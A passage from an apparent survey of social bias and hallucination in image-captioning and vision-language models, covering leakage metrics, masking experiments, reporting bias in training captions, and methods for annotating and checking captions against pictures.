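The examples so far suggest that a person's gender could affect the whole caption. In 2022, Hirota and colleagues developed a measure of this called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning). They replaced words such as "woman", "his" and "waitress" with a neutral marker, then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to guess the person's gender from the remaining words. If a caption describes someone "in a white dress", the classifier will probably guess that the person is a woman.

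For caption i, let sᵢ be the classifier's confidence in its guess, from 0.5 to 1, and let cᵢ be 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for N captions is the average of the two multiplied together:

score = (1/N) × (s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + s_N c_N)

The researchers calculated this once for the captioner's captions and once for human captions of the same pictures, training a separate classifier for each set. LIC is the difference:

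LIC = score for the captioner's captions − score for the human captions

A positive LIC means that the captioner's wording reveals more about gender than human wording does. Because people have a larger vocabulary, Hirota and colleagues first replaced any human word that the captioner never used with a placeholder. They used 5,966 pictures for training and 662 for testing, with equal numbers showing men and women, and multiplied the scores by 100.

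If the captions contained no clues, a well-calibrated classifier would be 50 percent confident and right half the time. Its score would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 25, so Hirota and colleagues treat 25 as the value for an unbiased captioner. OSCAR, one of the best captioners they tested, scored 48.5. Human captions scored 39.3, and the difference, 9.2, is OSCAR's LIC. All nine captioners had a positive LIC in the main test, although one fell to −0.8 with a different classifier.

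They did the same for skin tone but replaced no words, because COCO captions seldom mention race. OSCAR's captions scored 32.9 and the human captions 27.0. Both sets contained fewer clues to skin tone than to gender, but OSCAR's captions again contained more clues than the human ones.

A high LIC score is not evidence of invention, because the metric, like a word count, doesn't separate correct mentions from false ones. If more women than men in the pictures wear dresses, a captioner that mentions every dress correctly will score higher than one that never mentions clothes.

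The opposite failure is also possible. A captioner that ignored the picture and described everyone as wearing a suit and tie would constantly invent suits, but its captions would contain no information the classifier could use, so the score would be about 25. Its false-mention rate would be the same for men and women. A language prior alone can invent clothes, but inventing them more often for one group requires something in the picture to differ between the groups.

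### Hiding the person

Hirota and colleagues hid parts of the pictures to test whether the clues to gender came from the picture or from the language model. They tested OSCAR and an older captioner called SAT with the person hidden, with the object most closely linked to gender hidden, and with both hidden. In one example, the person was a man and the object was a bicycle.

| What the researchers hid | SAT score | OSCAR score |
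|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| The object | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| The person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Both | 37.2 | 39.0 |

Hiding the person changed the score much more than hiding the object did. But even with both hidden, OSCAR scored 39.0, almost the same as human captions of the complete pictures. Its score had fallen from 48.5, only about 40 percent of the way to 25. Hirota and colleagues concluded that the language model itself produced much of the bias.

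That conclusion doesn't follow. If the hidden parts had contained all the information about gender, the remaining pictures of men and women would have been indistinguishable, and OSCAR would have written the same kinds of captions for both. No classifier could then have guessed the person's gender correctly from the captions more than half the time, except by luck. So if the classifier did better than chance, the covered pictures must still have contained clues to gender.

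Clues to gender could still remain in many places. For SAT, the researchers covered the pixels inside the person's outline, which leaves a gap whose shape may reveal a skirt or long hair. OSCAR receives a list of regions from an object detector, and they removed regions that overlapped the person's box by more than 50 percent. If they calculated overlap in the usual way, as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover, a small region around a tie or a head would have stayed in the list. The rest of the scene also remained, including any objects linked to gender less closely than the one they removed.

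What surrounds a face can help a model identify gender. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas showed tightly cropped faces to the diffusion model MMaDA-MixCoT, it identified the gender of 92 percent of the men but only 69 percent of the women. With a wider crop, the gap almost disappeared. The wider crop included background and probably more hair and clothing, so the improvement doesn't show which of these mattered.

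The language model may still have contributed to OSCAR's score by making faint clues more obvious. A kitchen in the background might raise the chance of "woman" from 50 to 55 percent. If the captioner then writes "woman" and adds words that often accompany it, the caption will be easier to classify than the kitchen alone. But the caption can't contain more information about the person's gender than the covered picture did. The experiment shows that the captioners used leftover clues, but not how much the language model amplified them.

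The score is also hard to interpret because it depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its accuracy. A classifier that is right only half the time but always 78 percent confident would score 39 (0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39), so OSCAR's 39.0 could come from an overconfident classifier with no useful clues. That probably did not happen, because the same type of classifier scored only 26 to 28 for skin tone in human captions, where clues were scarce. If the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy and was the same for every caption, a score of 39.0 would mean that it was right about 62 percent of the time, and a score of 48.5 would mean about 70 percent.

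The covered pictures could be used to test invention more directly. A captioner has little or no evidence of what a hidden person is wearing, so most mentions of a suit or dress would be unsupported. Counting these mentions separately for men and women would show how often the captioner adds clothing based on the surroundings. Hirota and colleagues report only the combined score.

### Is the vision side or the language side to blame?

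Other researchers have tried to trace stereotypes to one part of a model, with conflicting results. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes more of the bias to images than to text. *Freeze and Reveal* (Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues, 2025) reached different answers for two models. *ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found skewed choices in tests of both the image and text sides. Howard and colleagues compared vision-language models with the language models they were built on. The results disagree partly because the experiments changed different things.

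| Work | Models | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | GLIP, an object detector | Hid the person, or made gender words neutral | Objects detected wrongly, for men and women |
| Kavuri and colleagues | CLIP and PaliGemma 2 | Retrained the vision or the language side | Accuracy in identifying men and women |
| Jiang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and CogVLM | Varied the faces or the gender words to choose from | Which gender or race the model linked to a job or trait |
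| Howard and colleagues | Five open vision-language models | Replaced the picture with a description in words | Differences in toxic language between groups |

The measure that Weng and colleagues used is closely related to the false-mention rate. For each of 66 COCO objects, they found how often GLIP reported the object when it was absent, separately for pictures of men and women, and added up the differences:

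bias = sum over objects of |false detection rate for men − false detection rate for women|

The total difference between men and women was 1.434. Comparing two random halves of the pictures of men gave only 0.278, and the same comparison for women gave 0.359, so most of the difference between men and women was not due to chance. Hiding the person reduced the total by 33 percent, and replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15 percent.

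However, GLIP doesn't write sentences, so an earlier "man" can't make a later "suit" more likely. Its text input is a list of categories to look for, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that such simple text probably limited the effect of language. Their experiment shows that a vision system can falsely report objects more often for one gender, but it doesn't test the process that makes people suspect the language side of captioners. Two thirds of the bias remained when the person was hidden, which agrees with the OSCAR results.

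Kavuri and colleagues retrained each side of a model in turn on examples that ran against gender stereotypes, keeping the other side fixed. They reasoned that the side where retraining closed more of the gender gap must have been more biased. They retrained on captions of celebrity photographs that mention fringes, beards and glasses, but the final test was to identify people's gender in scenes with occupations.

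For CLIP, which scores how well a text matches a picture, retraining the vision side reduced bias more than retraining the text side. In pictures of two people, it cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 30 points to 8, while retraining the text side cut it to 17. For PaliGemma 2, which writes text, the researchers concluded that the language side was more biased. The following results are for pictures of one person.

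| PaliGemma 2 | Women identified correctly | Men identified correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Language side retrained | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| Vision side retrained | 42% | 39% | 3 points |

Retraining clearly helped only on the language side. Retraining the vision side closed the gap by about the same amount, but it did so by making the model worse for everyone, mostly for women. This doesn't prove that the problem began on the language side, which has five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and so more capacity to learn a correction. Retraining may also have made the model better at the task in general, as the rise in men's accuracy from 46 to 98 percent suggests.

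The tests that Jiang and colleagues call "vision" and "language" both use the whole model. In the vision tests, the model receives two faces and must choose which belongs to, for example, the nurse. In the language tests, it receives a picture without people, such as a painting, and must choose the gender or race of the person connected with it. The researchers scored gender bias from 0, for an even split, to 0.5, for always choosing the same gender. For hobbies, habits and wealth, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.24 in the vision tests and 0.14 in the language tests. CogVLM scored lower in the vision tests, at 0.14, than in the language tests, at 0.23.

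They also came close to isolating the language prior by using a blank white picture. For someone who loves the outdoors, LLaVA-1.5 chose "male" 81 percent of the time with the blank picture and 100 percent of the time with a relevant picture that showed no person. Averaged over all the traits, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM leaned towards one gender by only 6 and 4 percent with blank pictures, but such an average can hide strong preferences in opposite directions.

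A blank picture is unusual input, and answering a direct question about gender is different from writing a caption. Still, the result suggests that the language model may supply an association and the picture may determine when it applies.

Howard and colleagues' comparison fits this account. They told each language model that it was looking at a picture of a person with a certain occupation and a certain race, gender or body type, then asked for five keywords describing that person. For each set of matched people, they measured the gap between the most and least toxic responses. The gaps in the vision-language models correlated with those in their language models, at between 0.50 and 0.77 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Most of the vision-language models had larger gaps than their language models, so combining a language model with vision seems to have usually made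 the gaps worse.

These correlations don't prove that the language model caused the gaps, because models trained on similar material could learn the same prejudices separately. The text also stated the person's race or body type, whereas a vision-language model has to infer it. The comparison covered toxic keywords, which are very different from invented ties, and left out the hair words that Howard and colleagues list elsewhere.

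The two results that favour the vision side come from CLIP and GLIP, neither of which writes captions. The results for models that do write text give the language side a larger role, but they also show the picture strengthening or triggering the language side's associations. So neither side alone seems likely to be responsible. None of these experiments counted invented clothes or hairstyles. The LIC experiment came closest, since clothing words can affect its score, but the score doesn't distinguish real clothes from invented ones.

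### When expectation overrides sight

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models report what they expect instead of what is visible. They altered familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Leading models at the time averaged only 17 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 40 percent when the models reasoned for longer before answering, then fell with still more reasoning.

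Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which means the background had helped the question trigger the expected answer. An office could similarly make the word "tie" more likely to appear in a caption, even though the man's collar is open.

*CounterCount* (2026) applies the same idea to parts such as ears and wheels. It criticises earlier tests for using leading questions or strange scenes, which make it hard to tell what caused an error. In its own pictures, what is visible in one marked area conflicts with the usual number of parts. This design is a better model for studying clothes, since an open collar is also a small detail that may contradict everything around it.

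Neither study tested people's appearance. The 2025 study used animals, logos, chess, other board games, optical illusions and patterned grids. The studies' error rates can't be applied to captions about clothes, partly because counting is a separate task and partly because the expectations differ in strength. The Adidas logo practically always has three stripes, while many men in offices don't wear ties. A captioner's expectation of a tie should therefore be weaker, though a collar that is small in the picture may also provide weaker evidence.

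### Does the picture fade as the caption grows?

A long caption could also make a vision-language model rely more on expectation and less on the picture. When the model generates a word, it gives different weights to the picture's vectors and to the words so far, a process called attention. The weights add up to 1, so each new word can reduce the weight left for the picture.

This dilution is modest by itself. Suppose a picture becomes 576 vectors and the model weights every vector and caption token equally. The picture's share of attention would be 98 percent after 11 tokens, the average length of COCO's human captions, and 79 percent after 154 tokens, about the length of the longest captions in the comparison of training data. Real models don't distribute attention equally, so a large loss is possible, but it would have to come from how a model learned to use its own text.

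Atabuzzaman and Thomas measured attention in LaViDa-LLaDA and found no sign that it was weaker for invented objects. On average, the attention from a word to each part of the picture was 0.0005 for both invented and real objects, and its spread was nearly identical. They caution that averages over the whole picture may be too coarse to reveal a difference.

Length alone didn't explain the errors in their tests either. MMaDA-MixCoT wrote the shortest captions of the six diffusion models, 64 words on average, but 39 percent of them contained a hallucinated object, the highest share of the six. LLaDA-V's captions averaged 108 words, and 31 percent contained a hallucinated object. Within a single model, shorter captions did go with fewer errors. When the researchers halved the number of steps for Dream-VL, its captions shrank from 76 to 56 words and the share with a hallucinated object fell from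 23 to 18 percent.

Even with a finer method, attention measurements would be hard to interpret for clothes. A captioner that invents a tie may give a lot of weight to the man's collar and misread it, or it may recognise the collar correctly and then add "tie" because that word often follows "suit and". High attention to the right place therefore doesn't prove that the picture supports the word. The measurements by Atabuzzaman and Thomas covered COCO's everyday objects, and their only tests specifically about people were of how well race and gender were recognised.

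## Where do the links between groups and appearance words come from?

When a captioning model adds a suit that the picture does not show, it repeats a pattern from its training data, which consists largely of pictures with captions. Paid writers wrote the captions in COCO, while larger collections use text from web pages or other models. A link between a group and a garment can come from who appears in the pictures or from which details the captions mention.

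### Who appears in the pictures

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, counted the people in 40,504 pictures from COCO. They had three workers judge the gender and skin colour of each person large enough to make out. Skin colour, rated from 1 (lightest) to 6, stood in for perceived race. Of the 28,315 people judged, 61.0 percent had lighter skin (1 to 3) and 8.1 percent had darker skin (4 to 6), a ratio of 7.5 to 1. Men made up 47.4 percent and women 23.7 percent. For the rest, the workers were unsure or disagreed.

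Darker-skinned women were the main subject of only 226 pictures. COCO's training set is about twice as large as the set those pictures came from, so if it has a similar mix, a captioner would learn to describe darker-skinned women from roughly 450 pictures.

Collections from the web have similar gaps. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports perceived gender, skin tone and ethnicity for a sample of Google's Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million pictures with text from web pages. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label about 200 million people in a collection of 400 million web pictures. The software failed to assign a race to more than half of these people.

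| Collection | Men for every woman | Lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned person | White people for every Black person |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2.0 | 7.5 | not labelled |
| Conceptual Captions (sample) | 1.2 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| LAION-400M | 1.2 | not labelled | about 4 |

A shortage of pictures of Black people gives a captioner fewer examples of how much their hair varies, though it doesn't by itself link them with dreadlocks. The settings of the pictures differ too. In COCO, sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appeared more than 13 times as often with lighter-skinned people as with darker-skinned people, although there were only about seven times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. Overall, though, the settings were a weak guide to skin colour. When Zhao and colleagues painted over the people, a classifier trained to guess their skin colour from the rest of the picture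 scored 55, with a margin of error of about 5, while random guessing scores 50.

### Which details the writers mention

Zhao and colleagues also searched COCO's training captions for words about race. If the training pictures resemble the ones the team had labelled, caption writers named race for 0.54 percent of people who appeared Black and 0.03 percent of those who appeared white. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race.

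Both percentages are small, but they affect what a captioner learns. Lighter-skinned people are the main subject of 9.2 times as many pictures as darker-skinned people. If that ratio also holds for white and Black people, the captions mention a Black person's race about twice as often as a white person's, even though far fewer of the pictures show Black people.

Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, found the same habit in English, German and Dutch descriptions of 1,014 photographs, with five descriptions per photograph in each language. The German and Dutch writers called someone white only to distinguish them from a person of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English writers did the same, with five exceptions. The researchers suggest that the writers treated white as the default because most people in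 their countries are white. They cite earlier work in which English-speaking writers called a woman "Asian" and Chinese writers called her "middle-aged".

Writers often mentioned ethnicity when people wore traditional outfits, such as Scotsmen in kilts. An AI captioner could learn this link in reverse and mention a traditional garment because of a person's apparent ethnicity.

Some evidence suggests that captioners invent the labels themselves. Zhao and colleagues tested six captioners trained on COCO, and one, Transformer, used racial or cultural descriptors for 14 pictures. For ten of these, none of the five human captions contained such a word. In two examples printed in the paper, Transformer wrote "Indian" and "Mexican" where the researchers judged that neither applied. The other cases are less clear, because people mention race so rarely in captions that the absence of a descriptor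 doesn't prove it wrong. Fourteen is also a small number compared with the roughly 11,000 pictures the researchers analyzed.

### Reporting bias

People describing a picture tend to leave out what they consider obvious or unimportant. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) give the example that people seldom call bananas yellow but do mention the colour of a yellow scooter. The object most often left out of COCO captions was mentioned for only about half of the pictures that showed it.

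The researchers separate what is in a picture from what people would say about it:

P(mentioned | picture) = P(mentioned | present, picture) × P(present | picture) + P(mentioned | absent, picture) × P(absent | picture)

This applies the earlier formula for a group's mention rate, mq + f(1 − q), to a single picture. Training captions record only what writers mentioned. If a caption doesn't mention an afro, the person may have had different hair, or the writer may not have thought the afro worth mentioning. A model trained on such captions learns to imitate what people mention rather than to report what is in the picture.

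To see how this could affect hair, suppose the training pictures show 100 Black people and 900 white people, and that 20 of the Black people and 5 of the white people have dreadlocks. Suppose also that caption writers mention dreadlocks 60 percent of the time for both groups, but any other hairstyle only 1 percent of the time. The captions will then mention dreadlocks 15 times and all other hairstyles about 10 times. Only 2.5 percent of the people have dreadlocks, but dreadlocks make up about 60 percent of the hairstyle mentions.

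Suppose the captioner receives a picture in which the person's hair is too blurred to make out. Its training captions mention dreadlocks for 12 in 100 Black people and 3 in 900 white people, a 36-fold difference in rate. The writers treated both groups alike, but a captioner that relied on these rates would invent dreadlocks far more often for Black people.

Reporting bias could also weaken the link between a group and an appearance word. People don't mention that a banana is yellow, because yellow is typical of bananas. If writers think of afros as typical of Black people, they might mention a white person's afro but not a Black person's. Reporting bias strengthens the link between "afro" and Black people only if writers compare everyone with the same default, such as a white person with straight hair. The evidence on race words suggests that they do, but applying it to hairstyles is an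 inference.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that "blonde" and "brunette" can indirectly mark someone as white. Writers may therefore describe everyone's hair, but name the colour for white people and the style for Black people.

Descriptions also rarely mention missing clothes. Only 27 of the 5,070 English descriptions used a negation to say what was absent, and some negations in the English and German descriptions were about people without shirts. A missing shirt is unusual enough to mention, but a missing tie in an office probably isn't. A captioning model is therefore trained on many captions that mention a tie and almost none that point out its absence.

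### Guessing gender from the scene

Caption writers also add details they can't see. Bhargava found COCO captions that give a person's gender when the picture doesn't reveal it. For a blurred figure doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, three of the five writers wrote "man" and two wrote "person". For someone sitting under a red umbrella by the water, three wrote "woman" and two "person". A captioner trained on these captions learns to infer gender from motorcycles and umbrellas. Once it has written "man", it is more likely to add a suit, as in the earlier example of a person seen from behind.

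Bhargava had the impression that writers assumed a person was male much more often than female, but could not count these cases. Contradictions between writers are easier to count. In 615 training pictures of one person, at least one writer used a male word and another used a female word. Four writers chose a female word and one a male word for 77 pictures, and the reverse happened for 47. A comparison with the pictures on which all five agreed shows that a lone writer contradicted the majority for 2.5 percent of the apparent women and 0.9 percent of the apparent men. If the majority was usually right, this suggests that writers mistook women for men more often than men for women.

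One of the pictures with contradictory captions shows a young child in a school uniform with a jacket and tie. Two writers described a "boy", two a "girl" and one a "child". One of the "boy" captions and the "child" caption mention the tie, while both "girl" captions mention only a uniform. This is just one picture, but it illustrates how the captions could link ties to boys more strongly than the photographs do.

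### From web text to trained models

Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely a model's associations follow its training data. For each of 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", they found the pictures in LAION-400M whose web text contained the word and calculated what share of them showed women. They then measured whether CLIP matched the word more closely with pictures of women or of men.

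The two measures agreed well. With three different sets of test pictures, a straight-line fit explained 57, 64 and 71 percent of the variation in CLIP's gender bias across words. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, it explained 63 to 64 percent. This is good evidence that such models pick up much of their gender bias from which words and people occur together. The remaining variation could come from less direct associations or from the training process.

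The evidence is weaker for appearance words and for race. The fit was looser for a second list of words, which included some about appearance. The researchers suggest that this list contains more general words, which often occur in text that isn't about people. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white. The study therefore supports the idea that models pick up gender associations from their data, but it can't show whether associations with words like "afro" or "dreadlocks" arise the same way.

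Girrbach and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe each of the roughly 200 million people. The printed examples include many appearance words, such as "long, straight black hair" and a "dark blazer". Someone could use these descriptions to count hairstyles and garments for each perceived group, but the counts would contain two kinds of error. The model may have invented some of the clothes, and the software that labelled gender sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If it labels someone a man because of a suit, that person adds to the apparent link between men and suits.

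### Captions written by language models

Hirota and colleagues (2024) studied training captions enriched by language models and measured both gender bias and invented objects. For gender bias, they used LIC, which measures how much more a set of captions reveals about gender than human captions do, and counted the captions that got the gender wrong.

| Captions | LIC of the captions | LIC after training a captioner on them | Captions with the wrong gender | Wrong gender after training a captioner on them |
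|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 0 | 5.5 | 0% | 3.1% |
| CapsFusion | 1.2 | 6.3 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| FuseCap | 14.3 | 17.3 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| ShareGPT4V | 17.4 | 14.3 | 2.5% | 3.4% |

LIC compares the human captions with themselves, so they automatically score zero, as they did on CHAIR. The figures after training are again the fairer comparison.

Caption length is a problem for LIC too, because ShareGPT4V's much longer captions give the classifier many more clues even if every word is true. CHAIR has a per-object version that allows for length, and by that measure the error rates were 2.2 percent for CapsFusion's captions, 4.0 percent for FuseCap's and 5.7 percent for ShareGPT4V's. LIC has no version that allows for length. But length can't explain all the differences in LIC, because the captioner trained on FuseCap scored higher than the one trained on ShareGPT4V even though its captions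 were about a quarter as long.

FuseCap's method suggests another explanation. Vision software lists what it detects in a picture, and ChatGPT combines the list with the original caption. If the list says that a man is in an office but doesn't mention his clothes, ChatGPT has only the text and could add a tie by association. However, CapsFusion also uses ChatGPT to merge text, and its LIC is close to that of the human captions. Its captions are much shorter, though, so ChatGPT may have added less.

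Human captions mentioned handbags about equally often in pictures of men and women that contained one, but ShareGPT4V's longer captions also mentioned them more often for men. The handbags were in the pictures, so this is selective mention, which reporting bias would produce if the model treated a man's handbag as more noteworthy.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, tried the reverse experiment, keeping COCO's human captions and gradually replacing its photographs with pictures from Stable Diffusion. They trained two captioners on each mixture. One, ClipCap, had a gender LIC of 3.6 with real photographs and 3.5 with only generated pictures, while its skin-tone LIC rose from 1.1 to 3.1. The other captioner's gender LIC varied between 2.2 and 7.6 with no clear trend, and its skin-tone LIC began and ended at 2.2.

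Together, the two studies suggest that rewriting the captions affects gender bias more than replacing the pictures. The comparison is rough because the studies used different captioners, and because Stable Diffusion generated the new pictures from the human captions. If a caption described a man in a suit, the new picture would probably show one too.

Developers can now get machine-written captions in very large numbers. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a new set of captions for pictures from nine groups of existing collections. The set took about 12,700 hours to produce on high-end AI chips, and its release includes tools for auditing similar sets. Several of the checks use only the captions, so, like word counts, they can't identify invented hairstyles.

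### Examples in the prompt

A captioner can also pick up a bias after training, from its prompt. Users sometimes include a few captioned pictures as examples of the descriptions they want. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, gave six vision-language models up to eight such examples, showing only men, only women or a mixture, and checked whether the models got the gender right in new pictures.

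The models tended to make more mistakes about the gender missing from the examples. The effect on captions was small. On COCO pictures, the largest difference was for Phi-3.5, which misgendered 2.25 percent of the women after eight examples of men and 0.79 percent after eight examples of women. The effect was much larger when the models had to choose between "his" and "her" in a sentence about someone at work. In pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5 percent of the women after examples of men and 9.7 percent after examples of women.

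Choosing examples that resemble the new picture didn't solve the problem. The researchers drew them from a pool with 538 pictures of men and 267 of women, so the closest matches were often men. With this method, Phi-3.5's errors favoured men about as much as when all the examples showed men. Standard scores for caption quality barely changed.

Xiang and colleagues counted gender words, so their results don't show whether examples of men in suits lead a model to invent suits. The examples may even reduce invented clothing by making captions shorter. Phi-3.5's COCO captions averaged 20.7 tokens without examples and about 10 with eight, which leaves less room to mention clothing.

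## How can a caption be checked against its picture?

Anyone looking at the photograph can tell that the bathroom caption is wrong about the suit. Measuring a false-mention rate requires the same judgement for thousands of captions, and some pictures will show only half a jacket, or hair that could be twists or locs (dreadlocks). Without clear rules, checkers may judge these pictures by their own expectations about who wears what.

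### From caption to claims

A caption can be partly true, so it first has to be split into claims that are each right or wrong. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for filtering unreliable claims out of captions, has written rules that require each claim to state one fact, make sense without the rest of the caption and add nothing the caption doesn't say. The rules exclude statements that nobody could verify from the picture, such as "the scene is dynamic". They also remove hedges, so "he appears to be wearing a tie" becomes "he is wearing a tie". Removing hedges is reasonable when counting invented details, because someone who can't see the photograph will probably imagine a tie either way.

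Whoever splits the caption shouldn't see the picture, since they might correct a mistake without noticing. *VisExMEM* (2026), a method for scoring captions, gives only the text to the language model that does the splitting.

Searching captions for particular words is quicker but less reliable. Wang and Lai (2026) point out in *CLOSE* that the standard program for CHAIR reduces "tied" to "tie", so a caption that correctly describes a woman's hair as tied back could count as inventing a necktie. The program also confuses the colour orange with the fruit and counts "no dog" as a mention of a dog. Such errors made up 127 of the 440 hallucinations the program flagged in captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model.

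### Labelling the picture

Next, several people label the picture without having seen the caption, because someone who has just read "a man in a suit and tie" is more likely to see a tie in a dark smudge below the chin. The annotators should answer the same questions about every picture, since asking about ties only when the caption mentions one would reveal what the caption says. Calculating the false-mention rate also requires a label for every picture.

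For each attribute, the annotators choose "present", "absent" or "not visible". The table gives one workable set of definitions.

| Attribute | Present | Absent | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afro | Tightly curled hair grown out into a rounded shape | Hair that is cropped, straight or in another style, or a shaved head | A hat covers the hair, or the head is out of frame |
| Locs | Hair locked together into ropes | Loose hair, braids or twists | Hair out of sight, or too blurred to tell locs from twists |
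| Braids | Three or more strands woven over each other, including cornrows | Loose hair, locs or twists | Hair out of sight, or too blurred to make out the strands |
| Suit | A jacket with matching trousers or skirt | No jacket, or one that doesn't match | A jacket is visible but the lower half is not |
| Tie | A necktie or bow tie at the collar | A clear view of the collar or throat, with no tie | A scarf, beard or hand covers the area |

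When annotators mark a hairstyle or garment as absent, they should also write down what they see instead. Otherwise, a caption that describes twists as locs gets the same label as one that describes locs on a shaved head.

The definition of a suit is strict, so the word can't be confirmed in a portrait cropped at the waist. A looser rule could accept any tailored jacket in such pictures. Either rule is defensible if the researchers choose it before reading the captions and apply it to everyone, so that the same jacket isn't called a suit on a man and a blazer on a woman.

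A check also needs a rule for how much of a garment must be visible. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a paper on software that shows shoppers how clothes would look on them, included a garment in its test set only if its hems, cuffs, neckline and waistband were all in view. For layered clothes, at least 90 percent had to be visible. These rules work for researchers who can discard awkward pictures, but they would exclude many ties, because a buttoned jacket covers the lower part.

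*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains captioners, uses a more flexible test. A claim passes if someone could point to the thing itself, or to visible evidence that justifies the claim "using ordinary world knowledge". For example, puddles justify saying that a road is wet. For clothes and hair, it is safer to require that someone could point to the thing itself, because ordinary world knowledge includes the assumption being tested, such as the belief that men in offices wear ties.

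### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between annotators can look impressive when an attribute is rare. If two people each marked 5 percent of the pictures at random as showing a tie, they would still agree on 90.5 percent of them, mostly because both had marked "absent". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

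The two random annotators would have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Kappa is worth reporting separately for each attribute and each perceived group, since annotators may find ties easy to identify and locs hard. But a high kappa doesn't guarantee accuracy, because annotators who know little about Black hairstyles could agree with each other while mislabeling twists as locs.

Label errors can badly distort a measured error rate. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, asked vision-language models whether objects had certain properties. For objects labelled as not being steel, the rate of false "yes" answers about steel was 45.5 percent. But 18 of the 20 objects that drew those answers looked metallic, and setting them aside cut the rate to 4.5 percent. Similarly, if annotators mark some real afros as absent, accurate captions that mention them will look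 like inventions, mostly for Black people. Someone should therefore recheck the pictures whose captions seem to contain inventions, mixed with other pictures so that they can't tell which captions are suspect.

People make mistakes in captions too, so an AI captioner's error rate needs to be compared with theirs. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) makes this comparison for captions that mention a person when nobody is there. It treats what most of an image's human captions say as correct, then scores each writer against the majority of the others. The same could be done for invented ties, using the annotators' labels as the standard.

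### A worked example

In this made-up example, a photograph shows a man from the waist up in front of a mirror. He has shoulder-length twists and wears a grey jacket over an open collar. The captioner produces the caption "a man with dreadlocks in a dark suit and tie in front of a mirror". Three annotators have already labelled the picture.

| Claim | Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The person is a man | Present, present, present | Supported, as perceived gender |
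| He has dreadlocks | Absent, absent, present | Mislabelled, as two annotators wrote "twists" |
| He is wearing a suit | Not visible, not visible, not visible | Unsupported |
| The suit is dark | No label | Not scored separately |
| He is wearing a tie | Absent, absent, absent | Invented |
| He is in front of a mirror | Present, present, present | Supported |

Only the tie counts as an invention. The picture is excluded from the calculation for suits because the annotators couldn't tell whether the person pictured was wearing one. The suit's colour depends on there being a suit, so scoring both could count one mistake twice. The published data should keep the annotators' split over dreadlocks, since a different third annotator might have made the decision unanimous.

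### Asking yes/no questions

Labelling takes time, so researchers often question the model directly instead. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" for equal numbers of present and absent objects. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, describe three ways it chooses the absent objects: at random, because they are common in COCO, or because they often appear alongside something in the picture, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen scene. The third way resembles asking about a tie when the picture shows a tieless man in an office.

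A model that always answers "yes" gets half of POPE right, so accuracy on present and absent things should be reported separately. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,430 pictures of faces in *Mitigating Hallucinations on Object Attributes using Multiview Images and Negative Instructions*. They turned human descriptions into questions whose answer was "yes", then had a language model swap in opposite attributes to create ones whose answer was "no". OPERA, a version of LLaVA-1.5 meant to hallucinate less, was right on 93 percent of the first set and 15 percent of the second. Because it said "yes" to most questions in both sets, its answers carried little information about the faces.

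*H-POPE* (2024) found that models leaned towards "yes" when asked whether an object was present, but mostly towards "no" when asked about attributes. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the questions, so a researcher asking models about ties would need to measure the bias on those questions.

Some of the apparent lean toward "yes" can also come from the scoring software. Jayakumar and Thilak found that LLaVA-1.5 always began its answers with a capitalized "Yes" or "No" token that included a leading space. One scoring shortcut instead compares the probabilities of the lower-case tokens "yes" and "no", which the model never produced there. On the hardest POPE questions, this shortcut gave a "yes" rate of 76 percent, although only 45 percent of the model's answers were "yes". Searching the written answer for "yes" or "no" avoids the problem for most models, but it failed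 for InstructBLIP, whose text didn't begin with the answer.

### Right answer, wrong caption

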